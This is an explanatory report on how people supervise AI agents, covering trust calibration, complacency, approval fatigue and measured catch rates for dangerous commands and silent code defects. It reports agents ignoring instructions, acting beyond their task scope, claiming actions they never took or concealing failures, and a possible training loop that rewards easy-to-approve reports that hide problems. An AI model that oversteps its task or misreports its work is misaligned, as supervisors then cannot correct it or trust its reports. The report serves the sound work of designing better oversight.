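# Designing human-AI systems around human psychology: feedback, trust and supervision when work is delegated to AI agents

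## What delegation, trust and supervision mean

Human supervision of AI agents means noticing and correcting the errors of software that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. The study of such supervision comes from human factors research, which examines how people perform when they work with machines. Researchers in that field encountered the problem decades before AI agents existed, in autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. People who hand work to a machine tend to check it less as it succeeds. They then see fewer of its errors, which raises their trust in it further. Designing around that tendency requires distinguishing between concepts that people often conflate in ordinary speech, especially trust and reliance.

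An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools, such as a mail account or a company's accounting software. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from the developer of the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. An agent given the receipts from a business trip reads each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, and files the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it has no information about the cap and, without a script for this step, ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

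An agent's capabilities depend on more than its AI model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses *action space* for the tools, permissions and systems available to the agent, and *harness* for the software that runs the loop and executes the tool calls. A firm that buys an agent can rarely change the model, but it can usually narrow the action space.

In an invented example, with invented numbers, a firm has an agent schedule 1,000 supplier payments a week. Twenty of them are wrong, because of a duplicate or an out-of-date bank account, for example. Each error that nobody stops costs the firm 400 dollars. Each check of a payment costs 2 dollars of the *supervisor*'s time. The supervisor is the person whose job is to notice and correct the agent's errors, and is often the same person who gave it the task. A fresh reviewer stops 60% of the errors they examine, and this share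 is called the *catch rate*.

With no checking, the firm loses 8,000 dollars a week to 20 wrong payments. A reviewer who could examine every payment without tiring would cost 2,000 dollars a week and stop 12 of those errors. The other eight would still get through and cost 3,200 dollars. The firm would be 2,800 dollars a week better off than with no checking.

### Handing over an action, handing over discretion

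A standing order at a bank pays bills unattended but needs very little supervision, because the customer has fixed the payee, amount and date. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), call this closed delegation: the client specifies the task completely and expects only execution. In open delegation, the client specifies a result and the agent works out how to achieve it. Their definition of *discretion* is that the client delegates some decision about the task along with the task itself. That decision may concern timing as well as method. For example, an agent told to "pay early where it makes sense" has to decide when to pay early.

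People have good reason to delegate openly, because they often lack the local and current knowledge to specify the task in full. Falcone and Castelfranchi also warn that the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the more likely its result is to differ from what the client expected.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) catalogued those differences. They ran a language-model classifier over 163,487 Reddit posts and extracted 6,623 accounts of agents departing from users' expectations. In 13.0% the agent had ignored an explicit instruction, in 11.5% it had strayed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, and in 7.5% it had acted outside the task's scope. In another 10.3% it had reported actions it never took. These figures are shares of complaints, not error rates. The researchers also showed 73 experienced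 users concrete scenarios and asked what had happened to them, and the answers bore no relation to the Reddit ranking. Those users judged the more severe failures harder to notice, which matters more for supervision. Only 14 to 17 of them rated each kind of failure, so the finding is suggestive.

The false reports show that an agent also has discretion over its *self-report*, the account it gives of its own work. The surrounding software, not the agent, writes the *action log*, which records what the agent did. A supervisor who reads only self-reports is relying on the agent's description of the job.

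*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions about who does what, together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four options for checking the result: the client can keep the checking, pass it to a third party, pass it to the agent itself, or give it up so that nobody checks. They add that the choice may be implicit. For example, a firm that switches on a payments agent without naming a reviewer has chosen the fourth option, probably without discussing it.

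### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed decades of research that had variously treated trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention and an act, and chose to define it as an attitude. *Trust* is a person's expectation that the agent will do the task well when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting the agent's work without doing or checking it oneself. It comes in degrees, so a supervisor who checks one payment in ten is relying on the agent for the other nine. *Trustworthiness* is how capable the agent actually is at the task.

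Separating trust from reliance is useful because trust only partly determines reliance. In Lee and See's model, beliefs shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust then shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances permit. Workload, time and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether they rely on it. A clerk who distrusts the payments agent may still approve Friday's batch without checking it because there are 300 payments left and an hour to go. Warning the clerk about the agent's errors won't change that. A colleague who strongly trusts the agent may check every payment because the auditors insist.

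When people can choose freely, though, they do act on what they believe. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people chose between accepting a simulated AI system's output and acting on their own, across 7,200 trials. Their choices depended mainly on how accurate they thought the system was, which could differ noticeably from its actual accuracy.

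So the quality of those beliefs matters. Lee and See sort the information behind them into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does and has done. *Process* is how it works and whether that suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether it is being used as they intended. For the payments agent, performance is the record of 980 correct payments in 1,000. Process might be that it takes bank details from the invoice rather than from the firm's own supplier file, which is worrying whatever its record. Purpose might be that the vendor designed it for domestic invoices, but the firm has just started giving it foreign ones.

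Lee and See report that trust resting on only one of these bases can be volatile, while trust with several bases holds up better. Most supervisors of AI agents probably have plenty of information about performance and little about the other bases. An agent's good record on last month's work is weak evidence of how well it will do a new kind of work.

### Too much trust and too little

*Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. Over-trust exceeds the agent's capability, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. Lee and See also distinguish the resolution and specificity of trust. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. A supervisor with poor resolution trusts an agent that gets 2% of payments wrong about as much as one that gets 10% wrong. *Specificity* is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments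 or to the system as a whole.

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests that people are poor at specificity. Participants encountered the same simulated system in grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with its accuracy fixed at a different level for each task. Each additional 10 points in a participant's rating of the system at the end of one task went with a rating 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

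The usual terms for the behaviour that goes with bad calibration come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers ignore how rare the problem being detected is. Suppose the firm adds an alarm that flags 90% of wrong payments and 10% of correct ones. In a week it flags 18 wrong payments and 98 correct ones, so more than four alarms in five are false, and a busy clerk soon learns to dismiss them.

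*Under-supervision*, the form of misuse that matters most with agents, means checking less than the agent's real error rate and the stakes warrant. A supervisor in the payments firm who stopped checking would save 2,000 dollars a week but let through 4,800 dollars' worth of errors that a fresh reviewer would have caught. The term applies whatever the supervisor's reason for checking too little, whether trust in the agent, tiredness or lack of time.

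### Complacency and automation bias

Much of the misuse described in the literature comes from two lapses of attention, which call for different remedies. *Complacency* is monitoring a system less closely when it has usually worked. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself.

The standard case of complacency is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty on 10 June 1995. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about 7 million dollars. *Safety Recommendation* (1997), sent to the cruise line by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traces the error to a loose antenna cable. Fifty-two minutes out of port, the GPS receiver lost its signal and switched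 to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The autopilot wasn't programmed to detect the switch, and it stopped correcting for wind and current.

The officers could check their position using radar, charts and an independent radio-navigation system. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one, but it was a different buoy. He did not confirm it by eye, and later said that the information on the central console had made this unnecessary. The next officer on watch never saw the following buoy but told the master that he had. He took no action when lookouts reported unexpected lights and then discoloured water ahead. The NTSB called this "overreliance" and partly blamed poor training and the design of the bridge system.

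Complacency may not be a trait of trusting people. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the failures of automation with constant reliability, while low scorers detected only 18.7%.

Automation bias can affect people even when they are looking at the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw each mammogram on a screen, with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8%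 when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high, and the review warns against applying the figures to clinics because the product did not exist.

In the payments firm, a complacent reviewer does not open the invoice. A reviewer with automation bias opens it, sees that the agent has marked it "matched", and reads the amounts as if they agreed. Making people open more invoices helps with the first and does little for the second. (The two do shade into each other. By the time the lookouts were calling out lights, the officer on the Royal Majesty was no longer short of evidence.)

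### Before, during and after the work

A supervisor can act at three points. The earliest is before the agent starts, by setting limits. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) uses "delegated-autonomy boundary" to mean the decisions about what a team may delegate, under what authority, with what oversight, and how control returns to people. In software, people make many of these decisions by setting permissions. Anthropic's products let a user mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. The payments firm might block any transfer to a bank account that a supplier changed in the past week, a limit that works even when the supervisor is tired.

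While an agent works, a supervisor can approve actions or watch and interrupt. An *approval prompt* is a request for a person to allow one action before the agent takes it. People start to pay less attention to these prompts over dozens of actions, which is called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's coding agent therefore lets people approve a whole plan at the start.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users of a coding agent shift from approving its actions to interrupting it as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they supervise the agent rather than supervising it less.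 That may be right, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many errors passed without one.

The agent can also stop without being told to. *Escalation* means passing a decision from the agent to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. Mittal and colleagues found complaints about agents that took consequential steps without asking and, less often, about agents that asked when they should have carried on.

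An audit happens after the work is done. The supervisor compares a sample of the work, or the action log, with what should have happened. This interrupts nobody and can cover a whole week at once, but it may reveal a mistake too late. The supervisor can correct a wrong payment only while it is still in the queue, and has to try to recover it once it has left the bank.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

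Trust, checking and errors affect one another in loops, which systems thinking divides into two kinds. In a *reinforcing loop*, a change sets off a chain of effects that strengthens the original change. In a *balancing loop*, the chain counteracts it. For example, people passing a café see full tables, take them as a sign of good food and come in, which makes the café look even better. This reinforcing loop also runs in reverse, because empty tables put people off and so the café stays empty. The queue at a full café creates a balancing loop, because as it grows, some people give up and go elsewhere, which limits the crowd.

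In the payments firm, a supervisor who checks fewer payments sees fewer errors, trusts the agent more, and so checks even less. This reinforcing loop can raise trust even if the agent doesn't improve. The balancing loop depends on complaints from suppliers. When a supplier is paid too little and complains, the supervisor goes back to checking for a while. But a supplier who receives the same payment twice may say nothing, which makes the duplicate a *silent error*, one that produces no visible sign of failure. The more of the agent's errors are silent, the weaker the balancing loop is and the longer trust can rise without evidence. A firm can supply some of the missing feedback with a *planted error*, a known, harmless mistake that it adds to the batch to test whether the supervisor catches it.

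## How success leads people to check less

A few weeks without a visible mistake from the agent can start a loop in which the supervisor trusts it more and checks it less. The loop continues because the supervisor finds most mistakes only by checking. A driver notices failing brakes without looking for a problem, but a supervisor mostly learns of a wrong payment by opening the invoice. Checking less may be sensible if the agent is good, but it also leaves the supervisor with less evidence of whether the agent is good.

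### The errors a supervisor sees

The number of errors a supervisor sees in a week is the number of payments multiplied by the agent's error rate, the share of payments checked and the catch rate. The payments firm handles 1,000 payments a week, with an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 60%. On average, a supervisor who checks 10% of the payments examines 100 a week, of which two are wrong, and sees 1.2 errors.

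The error rate the supervisor infers from those 1.2 errors depends on how they treat the 900 unchecked payments. Someone who counts them all as correct divides 1.2 by 1,000 and infers an error rate of 0.12%, about a seventeenth of the true rate. Few people would do that division on paper, but a supervisor makes the same assumption when they tell a manager that there was about one problem in last week's thousand payments.

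If this encourages the supervisor to check only 2% of payments, the apparent error rate falls to a fifth of what it was:

| Share checked | Errors seen a week | Errors that get through | Apparent rate, counting unchecked payments as correct | Apparent rate, counting only checked payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 8 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 18.8 | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 0.24 | 19.8 | 0.024% | 1.2% |

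The true error rate is 2% in every row. Checking 2% of payments instead of 10% lets through only one more wrong payment a week, so suppliers are unlikely to complain much more.

A supervisor who divides the errors found by the number of payments checked will, on average, estimate an error rate of 1.2%, however few payments they check. That is still too low, because they miss 40% of the errors in the payments they check. The estimate also becomes noisier as they check fewer payments. At 10% checking, the supervisor finds no errors in about three weeks out of ten. At 2%, even a supervisor who keeps careful records finds none in nearly four weeks out of five, and goes about a month between errors.

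All of this is arithmetic. Whether people respond to a clean record by trusting more and checking less is a question for experiments.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

The best-known early experiments used a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose operators could leave the controls on automatic or take over by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four of them, and Lee and Neville Moray published the work in papers in 1992 and 1994.

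In the first experiment, operators' trust changed gradually. A fault lowered it over several trials, and the effects of even a brief fault continued after the fault ended. In the second experiment, operators' use of the three automatic controllers depended on both their trust and how well they thought they could run the plant themselves. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in that use. The third experiment repeated the result with different faults.

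People may delegate more as they lose confidence in their own ability, even if their trust in the agent has not changed. A clerk who no longer schedules payments by hand, for example, may rely on the agent more because doing the job themselves now seems harder.

In the fourth experiment, Lee found that operators of a laboratory plant monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it.

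### Reliance as a closed loop

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, built a mathematical model in which each decision to rely on automation affects what the operator learns next. The operator starts with a belief about how capable the automation is. Trust follows that belief with a delay:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × current belief + random noise

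The number *s* sets how quickly trust responds. Gao and Lee used 0.5, which had fitted earlier data. If an operator's trust is 90 out of 100 and they now believe the automation deserves 100, their trust rises to 95 at the next step and 97.5 at the one after, ignoring noise. Self-confidence follows the same rule.

In the model, an operator's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their self-confidence. They switch to automatic control only when this difference rises above a threshold, and back to manual only when it falls equally far below zero. In between, they stay in their current mode. The threshold helps the model reproduce the data, in which operators tended to spend a whole trial in one mode. A supervisor with a similar threshold would not go back to checking at the first odd invoice.

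Whether operators use automation affects what they learn about it, because their beliefs about it can improve only when they have something to observe. Gao and Lee contrast an air traffic controller's radar with the automatic sorter on a photocopier. The controller can watch the radar without using its information, but nobody can see how well the sorter works without using it. In Gao and Lee's model, operators who can observe the automation move towards a correct belief, and do so faster if the display is clear. Those who can't observe it drift back towards their initial belief. When Gao and Lee simulated a fault that later cleared, operators were slower to return to automation like the sorter, because they had switched to manual control and could no longer see it working.

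In Gao and Lee's simulation, distrust persisted because people had stopped using the automation and so no longer saw how well it performed. With an AI agent, a payments supervisor's trust can persist because they use the agent without checking its work. The model would need to change to fit this supervisor. In the model, people drift back to their initial belief when information stops, but someone who treats silence as success drifts towards believing that the agent is nearly perfect. Gao and Lee did not simulate that case.

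They tested the model on 24 people running a simulated orange juice plant, and it accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance across four conditions. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they chose some of the model's settings to fit the same data. Each trial also began under automatic control, so every operator saw how the automation performed.

### Learned carelessness

People can also come to check less without trusting more. In *learned carelessness*, a person skips a step, nothing bad happens, and the saved effort reinforces the skipping. A clerk might skip checking account numbers against the supplier file on a busy Friday, hear of no problem, and skip it again on Monday.

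Lüdtke and Möbus (2005), in *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*, simulated this process in a pilot. Their case study, at Lufthansa's flight training centre, was the autopilot of a Piper Cheyenne, a small turboprop aircraft. The simulation started with the correct procedure for operating the autopilot and degraded it as learned carelessness would. They then used formal verification, which mathematically checks every possible case, to find the errors that the degraded procedure could cause. The method helps designers predict which omissions would be dangerous, but it doesn't measure how often real pilots make them.

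In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested a similar idea on people. They proposed a positive loop, in which good advice raises trust and reduces checking, and a negative loop, in which failures lower trust and increase checking. They expected failures to have the stronger effect.

The 88 participants were engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis and, if the student confirmed it, carried out the repair. Before confirming, students could open the relevant readings to check the diagnosis. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end of the session.

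Much as expected, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks among students who had seen no failure, then fell slightly below its starting level after one wrong diagnosis. Students who saw a failure at the start needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust they had lost.

The results for checking were less clear. In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, and the others opened 92.0%. Neither group's checking fell significantly during the session. At the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Whether the aid had been right 5 times or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

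This experiment supports the idea that success builds trust, and it shows that one visible failure can keep people checking even after their trust recovers. It doesn't show that people check less with each success. Two hours may be too short to see that, and Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually develop over months or years. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, they did find a decline in checking, but mainly of readings that were useful but not essential. Students kept opening more than 90% of the essential ones, which looks more like efficiency than carelessness.

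### Beliefs about AI systems

In a more recent experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's beliefs about a simulated AI system largely determined whether they delegated to it. Their confidence in their own ability had less influence. The system was right 30% of the time in grammar checking, 60% in travel planning and 90% in answering questions about images.

After every trial, though, the researchers showed participants the correct answer and the system's answer, even when the participant had delegated. Participants therefore lost no information by delegating. A supervisor who doesn't check a payment usually isn't told whether it was correct, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people who rely on a system stop seeing how well it performs.

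Participants were slow to revise their beliefs even with this full feedback. Those who generally trusted automation more also started with higher estimates of the system's accuracy. A payments supervisor who starts out too optimistic and checks 10% of the work sees about one error a week that could correct that optimism. Slow updating also slows the growth of unjustified trust, so its overall effect on the loop is unclear.

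### Reviewers of agent-written code

Software development offers a record of people supervising AI agents over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites this study as evidence that developers approve more agent-written code, and comment on it less, as they see more of it.

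One study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub between January and July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. About half of the reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely, and the rest did not change.

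Yu and colleagues tried to rule out explanations other than less careful review. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so simpler changes probably do not explain the rise in approvals. Reviewers also did not seem to be getting more lenient in general, since the approval rate for human-written code in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agent-written code rose.

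Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, however. Vendors updated the agents during 2025, and reviewers would be right to approve more code if it was getting better. The researchers consider this explanation, along with growing workload, but think the fall in comments points to habituation. They reason that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more code while inspecting it as closely as before. But a reviewer who inspects closely and finds nothing wrong will also approve without commenting, so comments would fall as code improved even if inspection did not change.

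A second analysis of the same data makes habituation look less certain. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined 10,104 comments and found no steady decline in how varied, technically specific or actionable they were. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth of each person's reviews and 17.5 in the last. When reviewers still commented, they seem to have been as careful as before. But this is weak evidence about reviews without comments, which is where careless approval would be. Changes in approval rates tended to come before changes in technical specificity, so a firm that monitored the wording of comments would probably get no early warning.

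Felder and colleagues asked 10 software practitioners how they review the plans that coding agents propose before starting work. Six skimmed the plans, limited their time on them or went straight past them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another spent under five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. A firm that measured only the time spent on plans would mistake this shift to later checking for complacency.

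### A possible second loop through training

Careless approval might also change the agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by signals such as how frequently users reject their work. A tired supervisor approves quickly, especially when the agent's explanation is fluent. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Supervisors then have even less reason to stop and think, so they approve more.

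Suppose the payments agent can either list three invoices on which the account number differs from the supplier file or report that all payments are ready to send. A clerk at the end of a long day will approve the second report sooner, and if approvals feed into training, later versions of the agent will produce more reports like it. This can happen without anyone at the developer intending it, because approval is easier to measure than whether the work was correct and properly examined.

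Mitchell and colleagues argue that this loop is a potential one. They cite research showing that users prefer and trust models that validate them, and that agents sometimes conceal their failures. Those findings make the loop plausible, but they don't show that tired supervisors have made any agent easier to approve. The loop's strength depends largely on whether a developer trains on approvals at all. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards feedback from other AI models, and they see this as a further loss of human correction. But the shift would also weaken the loop, because careless human approvals would have less influence on training.

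If the loop exists, a single customer can do little about it. The payments firm can improve its own checking, but every other customer's approvals also shape the agent it receives.

### Where to add a balancing loop

None of these studies follows the whole loop in one group of supervisors. The evidence for its separate links varies, and each link gives a designer somewhere to intervene:

| Link | Evidence | Possible intervention |
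|---|---|---|
| Apparent success raises trust | Measured in the laboratory by Manzey and colleagues | Let supervisors experience the agent's failures during training |
| Higher trust reduces checking | Lee found less monitoring of trusted automation; code reviews are ambiguous | Set the amount of checking by a rule |
| Less checking reveals fewer errors | Follows from arithmetic | Find errors by a route that doesn't depend on the supervisor |
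| Fewer visible errors look like success | Argued; the experiments gave people other evidence | Divide errors found by payments checked |
| Careless approvals shape later agents | Argued by Mitchell and colleagues | Compare approvals with independent checks before training on them |

A rule that sets how much supervisors must check keeps that amount from depending on their trust, but the rule can become less effective. For example, a supervisor who must open 100 invoices a week can open them without reading them. A balancing loop needs a signal that increases checking when it becomes too light. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals for a second reviewer and showing reviewers their approval rate next to the defects found later. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors and giving supervisors who miss them a break, a different task or retraining.

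The payments firm could also compare its records with suppliers' statements. Suppose this finds half of the wrong payments that the supervisor doesn't catch. If the supervisor checks 10% of payments, they would learn of 10.6 errors a week, 1.2 from checking and 9.4 from the statements. If they check only 2%, they would still learn of 10.1, so checking less would barely make the agent look more reliable. The statements would arrive too late to stop the wrong payments, but the supervisor would still learn that the agent gets at least 1% of payments wrong.

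## How many errors a supervisor catches

The payments firm assumed that a fresh reviewer would catch 60% of wrong payments. Firms that require a person to approve every payment are usually less careful and assume, without writing it down, that the person will stop every wrong one. The payments firm's case for checking depends on the catch rate, because a full check costs a quarter as much as the errors would and so saves money only if the reviewer stops more than a quarter of them.

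| Catch rate | Errors stopped a week | Loss avoided (dollars) | Gain after paying for the checks (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| 60% | 12 | 4,800 | 2,800 |
| 39% | 7.8 | 3,120 | 1,120 |
| 14% | 2.8 | 1,120 | −880 |
| 5% | 1 | 400 | −1,600 |

The bottom three rates come from 2026 experiments on people supervising coding agents. They don't transfer directly to invoices, but they are low enough to change the firm's decision.

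### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The two lowest rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that the company's coding agent would stop asking most users to approve each action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study and answered the agent's approval prompts. They knew only that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

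The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, which screens each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. In a commentary, Willison (2026) pointed out that the other 11% would still have got through.

Keeping the human reviewer as well would have done little to close that gap in this experiment. The automated check allowed 116 commands, and testers refused only six of them, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the software. If their misses had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

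Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and we can't tell whether individual testers became less careful as they tired. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through faster from the start. The drop is still consistent with approval fatigue, and 50 prompts is not many, since Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

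### Study conditions and real work

The 13.6% figure may underestimate detection in real work, because the testers were not protecting their own projects. A developer whose own database is about to be deleted has more reason to read the prompt. But the experiment probably also made detection easier, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous. In real work, a harmful action can look much like the routine ones around it.

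In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI read a set of mammograms that contained far more cancers than a normal screening list. They found a markedly larger share of the cancers than the original readers had during screening, but also raised more false alarms. So it isn't safe to assume that people always take more care at work, where the stakes are real, than in a study.

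Anthropic also has data from real use, though none of it gives a catch rate. Users approve 97% of prompts for single actions, but most of those actions are harmless and deserve approval. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent puts to them, so they don't approve everything by reflex. (A plan also offers more to disagree with than a single command.)

Anthropic then compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work, and nobody counted the harmful actions that users had refused.

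The direction of these results is probably more reliable than the exact figure. People who approve isolated actions during other work miss most of the dangerous ones, and seem to miss more as approval prompts accumulate.

### Where checking stops

People do better when they examine finished work, but they are still far from perfect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the required tests fail, and in the last two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements without failing the tests. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent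 before handing the code over.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.12 after a failure and 4.30 after a success. A manager who asks reviewers how sure they are will learn little about which errors they missed.

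The researchers also traced how far each participant got towards finding the defect:

| Stage reached | Cases | Where cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 ran only the required tests |
| Checked further | 65 | 23 made only generic checks |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 tested a risk unrelated to the defect |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
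| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects without passing through all these stages, which brings the total to 28.

More than half of the failures happened because people checked the work without looking for a specific error. They reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example, or even running a sensible test with a cancelled charge, would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not be zero. The payments reviewer can make the same mistake by adding up an invoice again, which confirms the amount but not that the bank account belongs to the supplier.

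Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They did not improve by checking more often, since the share of cases with some extra checking stayed at about 92% and 91%. They seem to have targeted their checks better, and they were clearly better at recognising a defect. Some of the improvement may have come from suspicion that would not last outside a study. One participant said that a failure in the first round had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

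Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more. Participants also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they didn't, so a firm that judges supervisors by their keystrokes could mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

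Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The rate varied even more between tasks, from 8% of defects fixed in the hardest to 75% in the easiest. A single catch rate for "code review" would hide most of this variation, and a payments firm should likewise expect different rates for duplicate payments and wrong bank accounts.

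### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people more careful with the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This difference suggests but does not establish that a single success is enough to undo the effect of a failure.

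That would be too strong. Only six people were in the group with the intervening task. The difference just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.046), and it remained after the researchers allowed for how hard each task was. But participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed about 40% of silent defects. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, their rate should have returned to about 40% and not dropped to 9%. Perhaps a success straight after a failure is especially reassuring, but chance is at least as plausible with so few people. (The paper reports that participants fixed 40% of all silent defects that followed a visible failure. Its own counts give 13 of 35, or 37%, which makes no difference to the argument.)

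The space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests the effect can last longer, since an early failure still seemed to protect students after as many as 20 correct diagnoses. Those students knew which readings would confirm a diagnosis, whereas the programmers had to work out for themselves what to test. Wariness may fade sooner when people have no specific check to carry out.

### Costly errors may be the hardest to notice

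A catch rate counts trivial and serious errors equally, which matters if supervisors are more likely to miss the serious ones. The 73 users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues judged more severe failures harder to notice. Across 23 kinds of failure, the rank correlation between perceived seriousness and perceived ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed.

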